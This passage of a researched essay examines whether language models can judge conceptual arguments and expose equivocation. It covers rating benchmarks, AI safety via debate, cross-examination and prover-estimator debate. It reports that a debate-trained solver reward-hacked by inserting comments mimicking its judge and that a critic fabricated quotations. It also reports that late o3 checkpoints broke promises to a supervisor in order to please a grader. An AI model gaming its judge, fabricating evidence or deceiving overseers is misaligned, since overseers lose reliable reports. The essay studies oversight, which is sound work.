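Random ratings reverse about half of the pairs, so a model that reversed every pair would have an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 means it got about 23% of the comparisons wrong (0.080/0.35), with each comparison weighted by the gap between the human ratings. The margins of error are roughly 0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

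Newer and larger models were generally better judges. Cooper and colleagues had thought they might not be, because companies may put more effort into training their best models to please users or to accept conventional ideas.

Extended thinking made little difference. In ten comparisons between versions with and without it, the thinking version's error was lower in six, higher in three and the same in one, and the difference was never larger than 0.015. But the prompt told all the models to think step by step, so the comparisons only test longer reasoning against shorter reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

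A low ranking error doesn't mean that a model's ratings are accurate, because a model could put every critique in the right order while rating them all far too generously. The study therefore also measured the average squared difference between the models' overall ratings and the human ones. On this measure, only a few of the leading models did better than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average rating, which was a little over 0.3. The leading models' ratings could help someone tell which of two objections was better, but they were much less useful for deciding whether a single objection was serious.

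### How closely the experts agree

LMCA depends heavily on one person's judgement. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, while the other five raters covered between 25 and 211 each. For 209 critiques, the study compared Cooper's first ratings with those of another expert, Caspar Oesterheld, using an error measure that covers all the dimensions. GPT-5 was further from Cooper's ratings than Oesterheld was, with an average error of 0.208 compared with his 0.139.

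In a closer check, four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The group then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Before these discussions, the raters' average errors against the group's final ratings ranged from 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Cooper's first ratings had an error of 0.123, which fell to 0.077 after she rechecked them.

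Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the view that being poor doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to call people unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth but not if they were born without legs. Cooper rated this critique 0.35, while three other experts rated it between 0.70 and 0.78.

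Cooper and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different intuitions about the example. It may also involve two senses of "free". The position is close to true by definition if being free means that nobody interferes, but false if it means having many options. The critique seems to be an argument for the second sense, which the position excludes, and none of the seven ratings measures whether the two sides mean the same thing by "free".

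Raters' lasting disagreements came more often from interpreting an argument differently than from disagreeing about its conclusion. They agreed closely on the strength of one critique although they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This supports rating arguments separately from their conclusions. But the disagreements over interpretation also mean that ambiguity is one of the main sources of error in the human ratings.

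### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged LMCA with two newer tests. LMCA now has 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, and Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques.

| Test | Weight | What a model has to do | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rate critiques as the experts did | About 85 |
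| ACCoRD | 20% | Give consistent probabilities and preferences | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answer questions about decision theory | About 100 |

The ceiling for LMCA is 85 rather than 100 because the human ratings contain errors that no model could predict. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the current LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. These scores can't be compared with the ranking errors from 2025. Neither measure penalises a model for rating every critique too high by the same amount, such as 0.2.

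ACCoRD asks separate copies of a model related questions and checks whether the answers fit together. For example, if a model gives one claim a probability of 30% but gives that claim and another a 40% probability of both being true, at least one of the figures must be wrong, because two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is by itself. Answers that pass a check can still all be wrong. Models generated nearly 14,000 such checks, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers examined and approved. Inconsistent answers could sometimes be a sign of ambiguity, because two copies might read the same word in different senses.

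DTBench has 407 questions about situations in which a model interacts with near copies of itself or with someone who can predict its behaviour. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, whereas random guessing would score 40%. Epoch AI notes that DTBench also has 130 questions about a model's own attitudes, such as what it recommends in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that has long divided philosophers. These don't count towards the score because they have no agreed answer. The score shows that Fable 5 can work out what follows in such situations, but not that it can tell which side of a philosophical dispute is right.

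Opus 5 had the highest index score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Full marks on ACCoRD and DTBench would contribute 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least 56. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues report that even the best LMCA scores were well below the ceiling of 85, and they loosely estimate that the best models will start to approach it around August 2027. Models released since August 2026 probably score higher than Opus 5 did.

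The researchers built the index because they want to improve these skills faster than more dangerous ones, so that models can help with AI safety sooner. The LessWrong contributor williawa (2026) opposes this approach in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*. Like the researchers, williawa thinks current models are relatively weak at conceptual reasoning, but argues that this weakness is a large part of what keeps somewhat misaligned models from scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of them).

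### Training a model to judge

Researchers can also use the expert ratings to train a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a model much weaker than Opus 5. Usually a model writes out its reasoning before it rates a critique, and researchers average several attempts. Training a model to reason better would require experts to write good reasoning for every critique, which takes far more work than rating the critique.

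The experiment therefore had Qwen answer at once with a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to each possible digit, *p*(*d*), and these give an average:

rating = 0 × *p*(0) + 1 × *p*(1) + … + 9 × *p*(9)

A model that splits its probability evenly between 6 and 8 thus gives a rating of 7. Training shifted the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so an answer close to the expert's was penalised only slightly. If training had used only the average, a model could have produced a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

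Qwen was almost as accurate without written reasoning as with it. In a small test before training, its ranking error was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. Training improved Qwen's rankings on the test set every time and closed about half of its gap with Opus 4.8. Longer training helped more. On one test set, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve.

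The improvement came mostly from recognising bad critiques. The table shows results on one test set for critiques the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Qwen's average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

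Before training, Qwen rated worthless critiques far too highly, whoever had written them. The difference between 29% and 10% suggests that the fluency or confidence of model-written text also raised its ratings. But part of this difference could come from how the researchers selected the model-written critiques. They had models write many critiques, used their best judge models to rate them, and mostly kept those that the judges disagreed about or rated highly.

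For example, suppose models write 1,000 worthless critiques and the judges overrate 50 of them, or 5%. If the dataset includes all 50 but only 100 of the others, a third of its worthless critiques are overrated ones. The researchers think this effect is fairly weak here, because they didn't select critiques for their ability to fool Qwen in particular.

Most critiques in LMCA have low ratings, so Qwen could have fallen to 0% partly by learning to rate everything lower. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also improved, and lowering every rating equally would have left them unchanged.

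Qwen could have improved its rankings by learning to recognise writing styles. In the 2025 version of LMCA, model-written critiques are weak more often than others, and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by giving low ratings to anything that sounds like a chatbot. To test this, the researchers had the trained Qwen rate reworded versions of the critiques. It still outperformed the untrained model, and each critique's rating hardly changed, so it hadn't simply memorised the original wording.

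Translation into Mandarin gave less clear results. The trained judge did better than the untrained one on three of the five test sets and worse on two, possibly because the training was too short. On the test set where the researchers tried longer training, the error for the translated critiques fell from 0.098 to 0.055.

Some superficial clues survive both rewording and translation. Cooper and colleagues warn about length, for example, and a long critique usually stays long. A stronger test would pair critiques of the same length and style, only one of which is correct, like the two about Aunt Dahlia. The researchers also expect a model trained to write arguments for such a judge to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

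### Reconstructing moral arguments

To check an argument for equivocation, a reader first has to work out its premises and conclusion, which few texts list separately. In July 2026, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues tested this skill in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They had a model extract arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on ethics, and rejected about a third of the arguments in an expert review. They then gave twelve models either the premises or the conclusion of each remaining argument and asked them to supply the missing part.

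One argument concerns a machine that would give its user the greatest possible pleasure but cut them off from reality. The first premise is that refusing the machine would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered. The second is that refusing it is not irrational, because friendship and knowledge have value of their own. The conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing with value in itself.

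The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were better at finding premises than conclusions. Much of the difficulty came from the test itself:

- Models often listed between three and six conclusions when the answer key had only one, which lowered their precision.
- If the key combined two claims in one sentence and a model stated them separately, the model could get no credit.
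- Some models gave a more general conclusion than the one in the key.

Kierans and colleagues then tried clearer instructions on five newer models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its F1 on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Giving all five models the same improved instructions raised their average from 0.51 to 0.58. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but these figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the results.

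No people took the test, so it is unclear how good these scores are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and agreed only moderately with a human grader (kappa of about 0.52).

Removing the original passage barely lowered the models' scores for finding conclusions and often raised them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 rose by 0.13 to 0.27. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned these well-known arguments. A model that relies on memory could miss an equivocation. It might reconstruct the standard version of an argument, in which every word keeps one sense, when the given text uses a word in two senses.

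## Does setting models against each other expose an ambiguous argument?

Debate between models can in principle expose an ambiguous argument, because the right question forces a debater to settle on one meaning. In recent experiments, people judged more accurately after reading a debate, while weaker models acting as judges improved less reliably. But no experiment seems to have measured how often debate reveals an equivocation, and nearly all the experiments used questions with known answers.

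### How debate is supposed to work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated to check directly. Two models take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training then rewards the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy.

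The judge doesn't have to understand the whole argument. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and the other claims it contains a bug. They may narrow their disagreement to one function, then to one step inside it, and finally to which version of a software library is installed. The judge can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

Narrowing a dispute in this way only works if each claim keeps its meaning when the debaters take it out of context.

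### Ambiguous claims and cross-examination

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of debate that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019 with people as the debaters. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free discussion, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of the argument. The team therefore made the debaters split their arguments into short claims, choose a disputed one and debate only that.

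This made ambiguity a bigger problem because an argument and its supporting claims had to fit into 250 characters, too few to define an unfamiliar concept. A dishonest debater could argue that X is true and that X implies Y, where X was true in one sense and implied Y only in another. If the opponent attacked either claim, the debater could say they had meant whichever sense made that claim true. This is equivocation, and Barnes and colleagues compare it to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a modest one under attack.

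In one of their examples, a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

| Meaning of "between" | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Would the two claims give five primes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both end points count | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | No, they count 5 twice |
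| Only the upper end point counts | True (2, 3, 5) | False (only 7) | Yes |

The debater can name 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second claim, or reply that each range starts just after its lower number if the opponent disputes the addition. Cross-examination remedies this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it made the claims. The copy has no information about which claim the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning.

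1. The opponent asks the copy whether 5 counts as being between 5 and 10.
2. If the copy answers no, the opponent attacks the second claim, and the judge only has to see that 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10.
3. If the copy answers yes, the opponent attacks the addition, because both claims count 5.
4. If several copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

People can't be copied, so the team had to approximate copying with rules such as replaying the debate from an earlier round. A developer can easily copy a model by restoring the conversation as it stood when the model wrote a given sentence.

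The ambiguities in the physics questions were less clear-cut. In one debate, a floating iceberg contained a large air bubble, and the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together or only the ice. "Displacement" could mean the volume or the weight, of water or of air. Explaining the trick to the judge within the character limit didn't work reliably. Asking a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" included the air would have given the honest debater one clear claim to attack.

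Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several such cases but left some problems open. A debater might stay so vague that no answer could be used against it. Some concepts might need more clarification than a judge has time to read. The rules also reward a model for agreeing with its own copies while being hard for its opponent to predict, and the team suspected this would make training unstable.

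Debate can also raise false alarms, because the rules let a debater ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, at least one of ten will be wrong about 65% of the time, so an opponent could make a sound argument look equivocal. Showing the judge all ten answers would mostly fix this.

A debater also has to suspect that a word's meaning has shifted before asking about it. That is likely when the opponent shifts the meaning on purpose and both debaters are copies of the same model, since each can guess the other's strategy. When a model equivocates by accident, a second copy may miss the shift too.

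### Errors that neither side can find

Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* described a problem that cross-examination didn't solve. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, even though neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in practice. If an argument with a single flaw is repeatedly split in half and the honest debater has to guess which half to examine, the chance that the chosen part still contains the flaw after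 ten splits is 1 in 1,024.

The problem also came up when Barnes argued both sides of an ordinary physics question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to prove one jet went farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where it went wrong.

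Judges can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims, each 99% certain, it is only about 74% certain.

A gradual change of meaning could be an error of this kind, though this is an inference, since Barnes and Christiano don't discuss such changes. Suppose a paper first uses "goal" for an outcome a system tends to produce, then for one it represents internally, then for one it plans towards, and finally for one it would protect from interference. Each use is close to the one before, so a critic who compares neighbouring steps may find nothing clearly wrong, although the first and last meanings are very different.

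A shift in a word's meaning should still be easier to expose than the factors of a huge number are to find. A critic can skip the middle of the argument and ask two saved copies of the model making it, one from the first page and one from the last, what "goal" means. If their definitions differ, the critic can test whether the conclusion needs both. This fails if the answers are vague enough to cover every use, or if the critic doesn't know which of the paper's many terms to ask about.

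### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim, states whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. The prover scores more the further off the estimate was, and loses points if it named the wrong direction. After the last split, a human judges the remaining claim.

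Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and both models know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 90% and still reject the conclusion. If the prover picks a claim at random, it is probably true, so the 90% estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about one percentage point. A prover that can't show where the estimates are wrong therefore can't benefit from hiding a mistake.

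The same rules could help with a gradual change of meaning. The estimator could assign a small probability to a shift at each step without locating it. But a sound argument must still be accepted when its steps are doubted in this way, so the method needs arguments that are "stable", meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the verdict changes must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

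An example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues can be worked through with 24 studies of a drug, 16 of which find it effective. Four of the 16 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance of losing the majority. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its premises, ρ is 10, and the same 1% can grow to 10%. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With three levels, the drug example needs roughly 64 debates and the ten-premise argument roughly 1,000.

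Many philosophical arguments are chains that need every premise, so they are probably among the less stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their method will reject some correct arguments because they are unstable. They prove that even when stability fails, an estimator with computing effort comparable to a dishonest prover's can beat that prover on average. An honest prover is sure to win only if it can find a stable way to split the argument and can answer every claim in it. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

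The proofs also assume that each small claim has a correct answer and that the final human judgement is right. A claim such as "the system has a goal" has no single correct answer until someone specifies what "goal" means. Splitting an argument into smaller claims can remove the context that made the meaning clear, as it did in the physics debates.

### Do judges reach better answers after a debate?

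Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with this consultant than with a debate. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

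One of these studies, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the text containing the answer. Making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that this advantage weakens when the judge can also see the text, so some of the benefit came from debaters finding quotations. Someone checking a paper for equivocation already has the whole text and needs help with the reasoning.

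Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong opinions. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half sceptical, judged specific claims about it with the help of GPT-4o. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The table gives the share of correct judgements before and after.

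| Judges | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | Not tested | 84.9% → 90.4% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate mainly helped people who were already right to stay right. Among those with mainstream views, judgements went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, debate's final lead over consultancy was only 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

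Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement, but it started from a low base because they made sure that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Correct judgements rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. This is a clear improvement, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance.

Results for the model judges were mixed. Some had little room to improve, since they were right more than 84% of the time before reading anything. That doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, although its decline after debates was small enough to be due to chance. Another approach is to have the two models resolve their disagreement together instead of trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but with stronger judges it did slightly worse than debate.

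Carro and colleagues also had to deal with ambiguity, because models trained to be truthful might avoid defending a false statement by interpreting it so loosely that both debaters hold the same view in different words. They therefore instructed each debater to keep to one general position on the topic throughout. This kept the debates meaningful but removed some ambiguity in advance, so the study didn't test whether a debate would expose it.

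### Is one critic enough?

Debate may help a judge even without a long exchange. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a programming or logic problem and a critic either agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The strong model always defended its own answer, never an opposing one assigned to it. Adding the critic raised the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

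Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Later rebuttals changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts for the three successful pairs and didn't improve accuracy. One independent critique therefore works about as well as a debate and takes much less compute, at least on tasks like these.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's claims. A judge that does this with an accusation of equivocation would repeat it without testing whether the argument works with a single sense of the disputed term.

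Research on critiques without a debate goes back at least to William Saunders and colleagues in 2022. As Elasky and colleagues describe that work, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, but the models could also invent problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, and their own answers were harder to criticise.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so researchers can check whether a critic finds the right one. On most of its datasets, the leading models of the time already performed at or above a conservative estimate of expert ability. This result depends partly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which decided whether a model's description of an error matched the expert's. Even people who knew both the correct and the flawed answer found it unclear where some errors were. An equivocation is also hard to locate, because a critic can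 fairly blame the first premise if the ambiguous word is read in one sense, or the second premise if it is read in the other.

### Training critics to win

These experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, while the original proposal was to train them through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The model was rewarded more as solver when the judge accepted the answer, and more as critic when the judge rejected it.

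Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, including by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

The critic's behaviour is less encouraging for detecting equivocation. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to object to harmless ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether "number" meant a real or a complex number. The judge rarely accepted these objections. The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

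Critics also won almost every time in early trials without a word limit, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. Tight limits had made ambiguity easier to exploit in the 2019 debates, so limits that stop critics from winning by length may also make equivocation harder to expose.

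Finding an error and convincing the judge of it are separate skills. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers, it became good at classifying solutions as right or wrong but was slow to learn to persuade the judge of the correct verdict.

### Questions without an answer key

It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to conceptual arguments. The COVID-19 claims were controversial, but experts had established whether each one was true. Elasky and colleagues treat transfer to less clear-cut questions as an untested hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when no objective answer exists.

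Researchers also tend to remove ambiguous questions from their tests. While preparing dishonest arguments, Barnes and colleagues sometimes found that a question was underspecified and that a second answer had a reasonable case. They counted this as a defect because they wanted questions with one clearly right answer. In philosophy, though, finding that a question has two readings can be the most useful result of a discussion.

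Debate requires the judge to name a winner, even in a dispute such as whether poverty makes people less free, where each side could be right in its own sense of "free". Barnes and colleagues also tell judges to assume that at least one debater is completely honest and never misleading. That assumption is wrong if both debaters are confused about the same word. A judge of conceptual arguments would need the option of ruling that the two sides are answering different questions.

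Cross-examination itself depends less on known answers. If one copy of a model defines "free" as "not interfered with" and another defines it as "having many options", a judge can see the difference without knowing whether poverty reduces freedom. It is harder to judge whether the argument needs both meanings. Experts may disagree about that too, as LMCA's raters sometimes disagreed about how to interpret an argument.

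## Would a model that checks alignment arguments for equivocation reduce errors or add to them?

An equivocation checker would probably reduce errors if it raised few false alarms and people who understood the argument reviewed its reports. It could add errors if authors accepted its reports without checking them, or if developers trained other models to satisfy it. None of the experiments in the earlier sections tested such a checker on alignment research, so these predictions rest on related experiments and on reasoning about how people would use it.

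### An argument the checker should catch

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model, and researchers call the score the reward. Here is a simple argument about such training:

1. Training makes a system optimise reward.
2. Whatever optimises something has that thing as its goal.
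3. Whatever has a goal resists losing it.
4. Therefore, a trained system resists losing reward as its goal.

"Optimise" here can mean that training selected the system for scoring well, which is a fact about its history. It can also mean that the system represents reward and pursues it, which is a fact about how it makes decisions now.

| Sense of "optimise" | "Training makes a system optimise reward" | "Whatever optimises something has it as its goal" | Does it follow that reward is the system's goal? |
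|---|---|---|---|
| Training selected it for scoring well | True if training works | False | Yes |
| It represents and pursues reward | Needs evidence about the system | True, or nearly so | Yes |
| Selected, then pursues | True | True, or nearly so | No |

Premise 2 is false in the selection sense because a system can score well without having the score as its goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Training had selected the agent for collecting coins, even though that was not its goal.

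Someone who supports premise 1 by describing how training works, and then treats premise 2 as obvious, has equivocated. The description supports premise 1 only in the selection sense. The argument also needs the claim that selecting systems for high scores produces systems that pursue high scores. That may be true, but the argument doesn't support it.

"Goal" also needs to be checked for equivocation. A chess program pursues checkmate in every game, but it does nothing to stop a user from changing its settings. Premise 3 is plausible only for a goal that a system keeps across situations and can plan to protect. A checker that examined only "optimise" would miss this second gap.

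### Testing whether a model pursues reward

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested premise 1 in the pursuit sense. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour that developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues what its developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

The researchers took checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from a run that produced versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no examples of a model acting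 on those preferences to imitate.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

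The documents give the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences because a change in beliefs about the grader alone would be hard to interpret. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because it assumes that users like it too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

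The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others.

So premise 1 can be tested in the pursuit sense, and it seems at least partly true of the late checkpoint on these tasks. A critic who finds the equivocation in the original argument has shown that the argument fails, but hasn't ruled out that trained systems pursue reward.

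The study does not settle premise 3. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A model of the second kind might protect its other objective but make no effort to keep reward as a goal. They also define reward-seeking relative to a particular kind of task, while premise 3 requires a goal that persists. Their evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

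These results also suggest that a checker should list the evidence each premise needs, not just report "equivocation". An argument equivocates only if no single sense of a key term makes all its premises true. If later research showed that trained systems pursue reward as a lasting goal, the same four sentences would pass this test in the pursuit sense. The verdict of equivocation would then be out of date, but the list of evidence would still be useful.

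### Does the case for AI risk depend on words?

In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argues that alignment researchers often rely on suggestive names in place of arguments. The post lists about 20 terms and phrases, including "reward", "agent", "utility" and "optimal". "Objective", for example, can mean the loss function used in training or something that strongly controls an AI's choices. Turner responds to the claim that AIs "are incentivized to" do things by writing that "reward optimizes the AI, but AI probably won't optimize the reward". The o3 results are evidence against the second half of that sentence, at least for the late checkpoint.

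Turner revives a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976 about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested calling such a part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. Turner recommends similar replacements, at least in private thought, and claims that much of the case for accidents with AI comes down to "subtle word games".

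Several readers disagreed in the comments. One accepted that the terms mislead people but denied that well-made arguments for risk depend on them, citing an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Turner replied that this argument relies on the word "reward", and that without the word it is harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals. The reader answered that one could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and lose nothing. The two could make progress by writing out the argument with that replacement and checking each step, as a checker would.

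Another reader proposed criticizing arguments instead of language. In technical work, an "expectation" is a probability-weighted average, and this reader did not want to add a caveat each time to prove that they weren't imagining a mind that expects things. The reader suggested assuming that a speaker isn't confused until a term leads someone to a wrong conclusion, when a critic can unpack the term and show the mistake. Turner answered that the charge of confusion came from talking to people and finding mistakes that matched their wording, and estimated having lost about 3,000 hours to such confusions.

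A checker should follow the second reader's rule in its reports, because a change of sense is harmless unless an inference depends on it. In Turner's own sentence about reward, for example, "optimizes" means "shapes" in the first half and "pursues" in the second, but no conclusion depends on the repetition. Turner's experience is still useful for deciding which words to examine first.

Ambiguous terms may also persist because they are useful to the people who use them. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes "glosslighting", in which a familiar word suggests a strong claim but speakers can retreat to a narrow technical definition when challenged. An "agent" sounds like a being that deliberates and forms intentions, but in technical use it may be a program that maps inputs to outputs. "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but researchers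 often measure something narrower, such as how well a model's outputs match recorded preferences. Mixed audiences and rewards for exciting claims can sustain this pattern even when no one intends to mislead.

Equivocation requires an argument, so using a word differently for two audiences is not enough. Someone would commit it by arguing that a model shares human values because it scored well on alignment tests and aligned models share human values. A checker could look for such steps by comparing how a paper uses a term in its title and conclusion with how it uses the same term in its methods section. LaCroix and colleagues mention a well-known paper whose title states that a way of prompting language models "elicits reasoning", although its text leaves open whether the models are actually "reasoning".

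They also offer literal replacements for loaded terms, to help with communicating with the public. Some of these clarify, such as describing an agent as a model in a control loop with memory and tools, but others assume an answer to a disputed question. For example, replacing "scheming" with "goal-conditioned text produced under certain prompts or incentives" suggests that scheming is only text. Whether a model covertly pursues a goal is an empirical question, and a checker that relied on these replacements would settle it by definition.

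### How a checker could work

The test for equivocation can be turned into a procedure with five steps.

1. Reconstruct the argument. The checker lists the premises and the conclusion, quotes the sentence behind each one, and marks any premise that it had to add.
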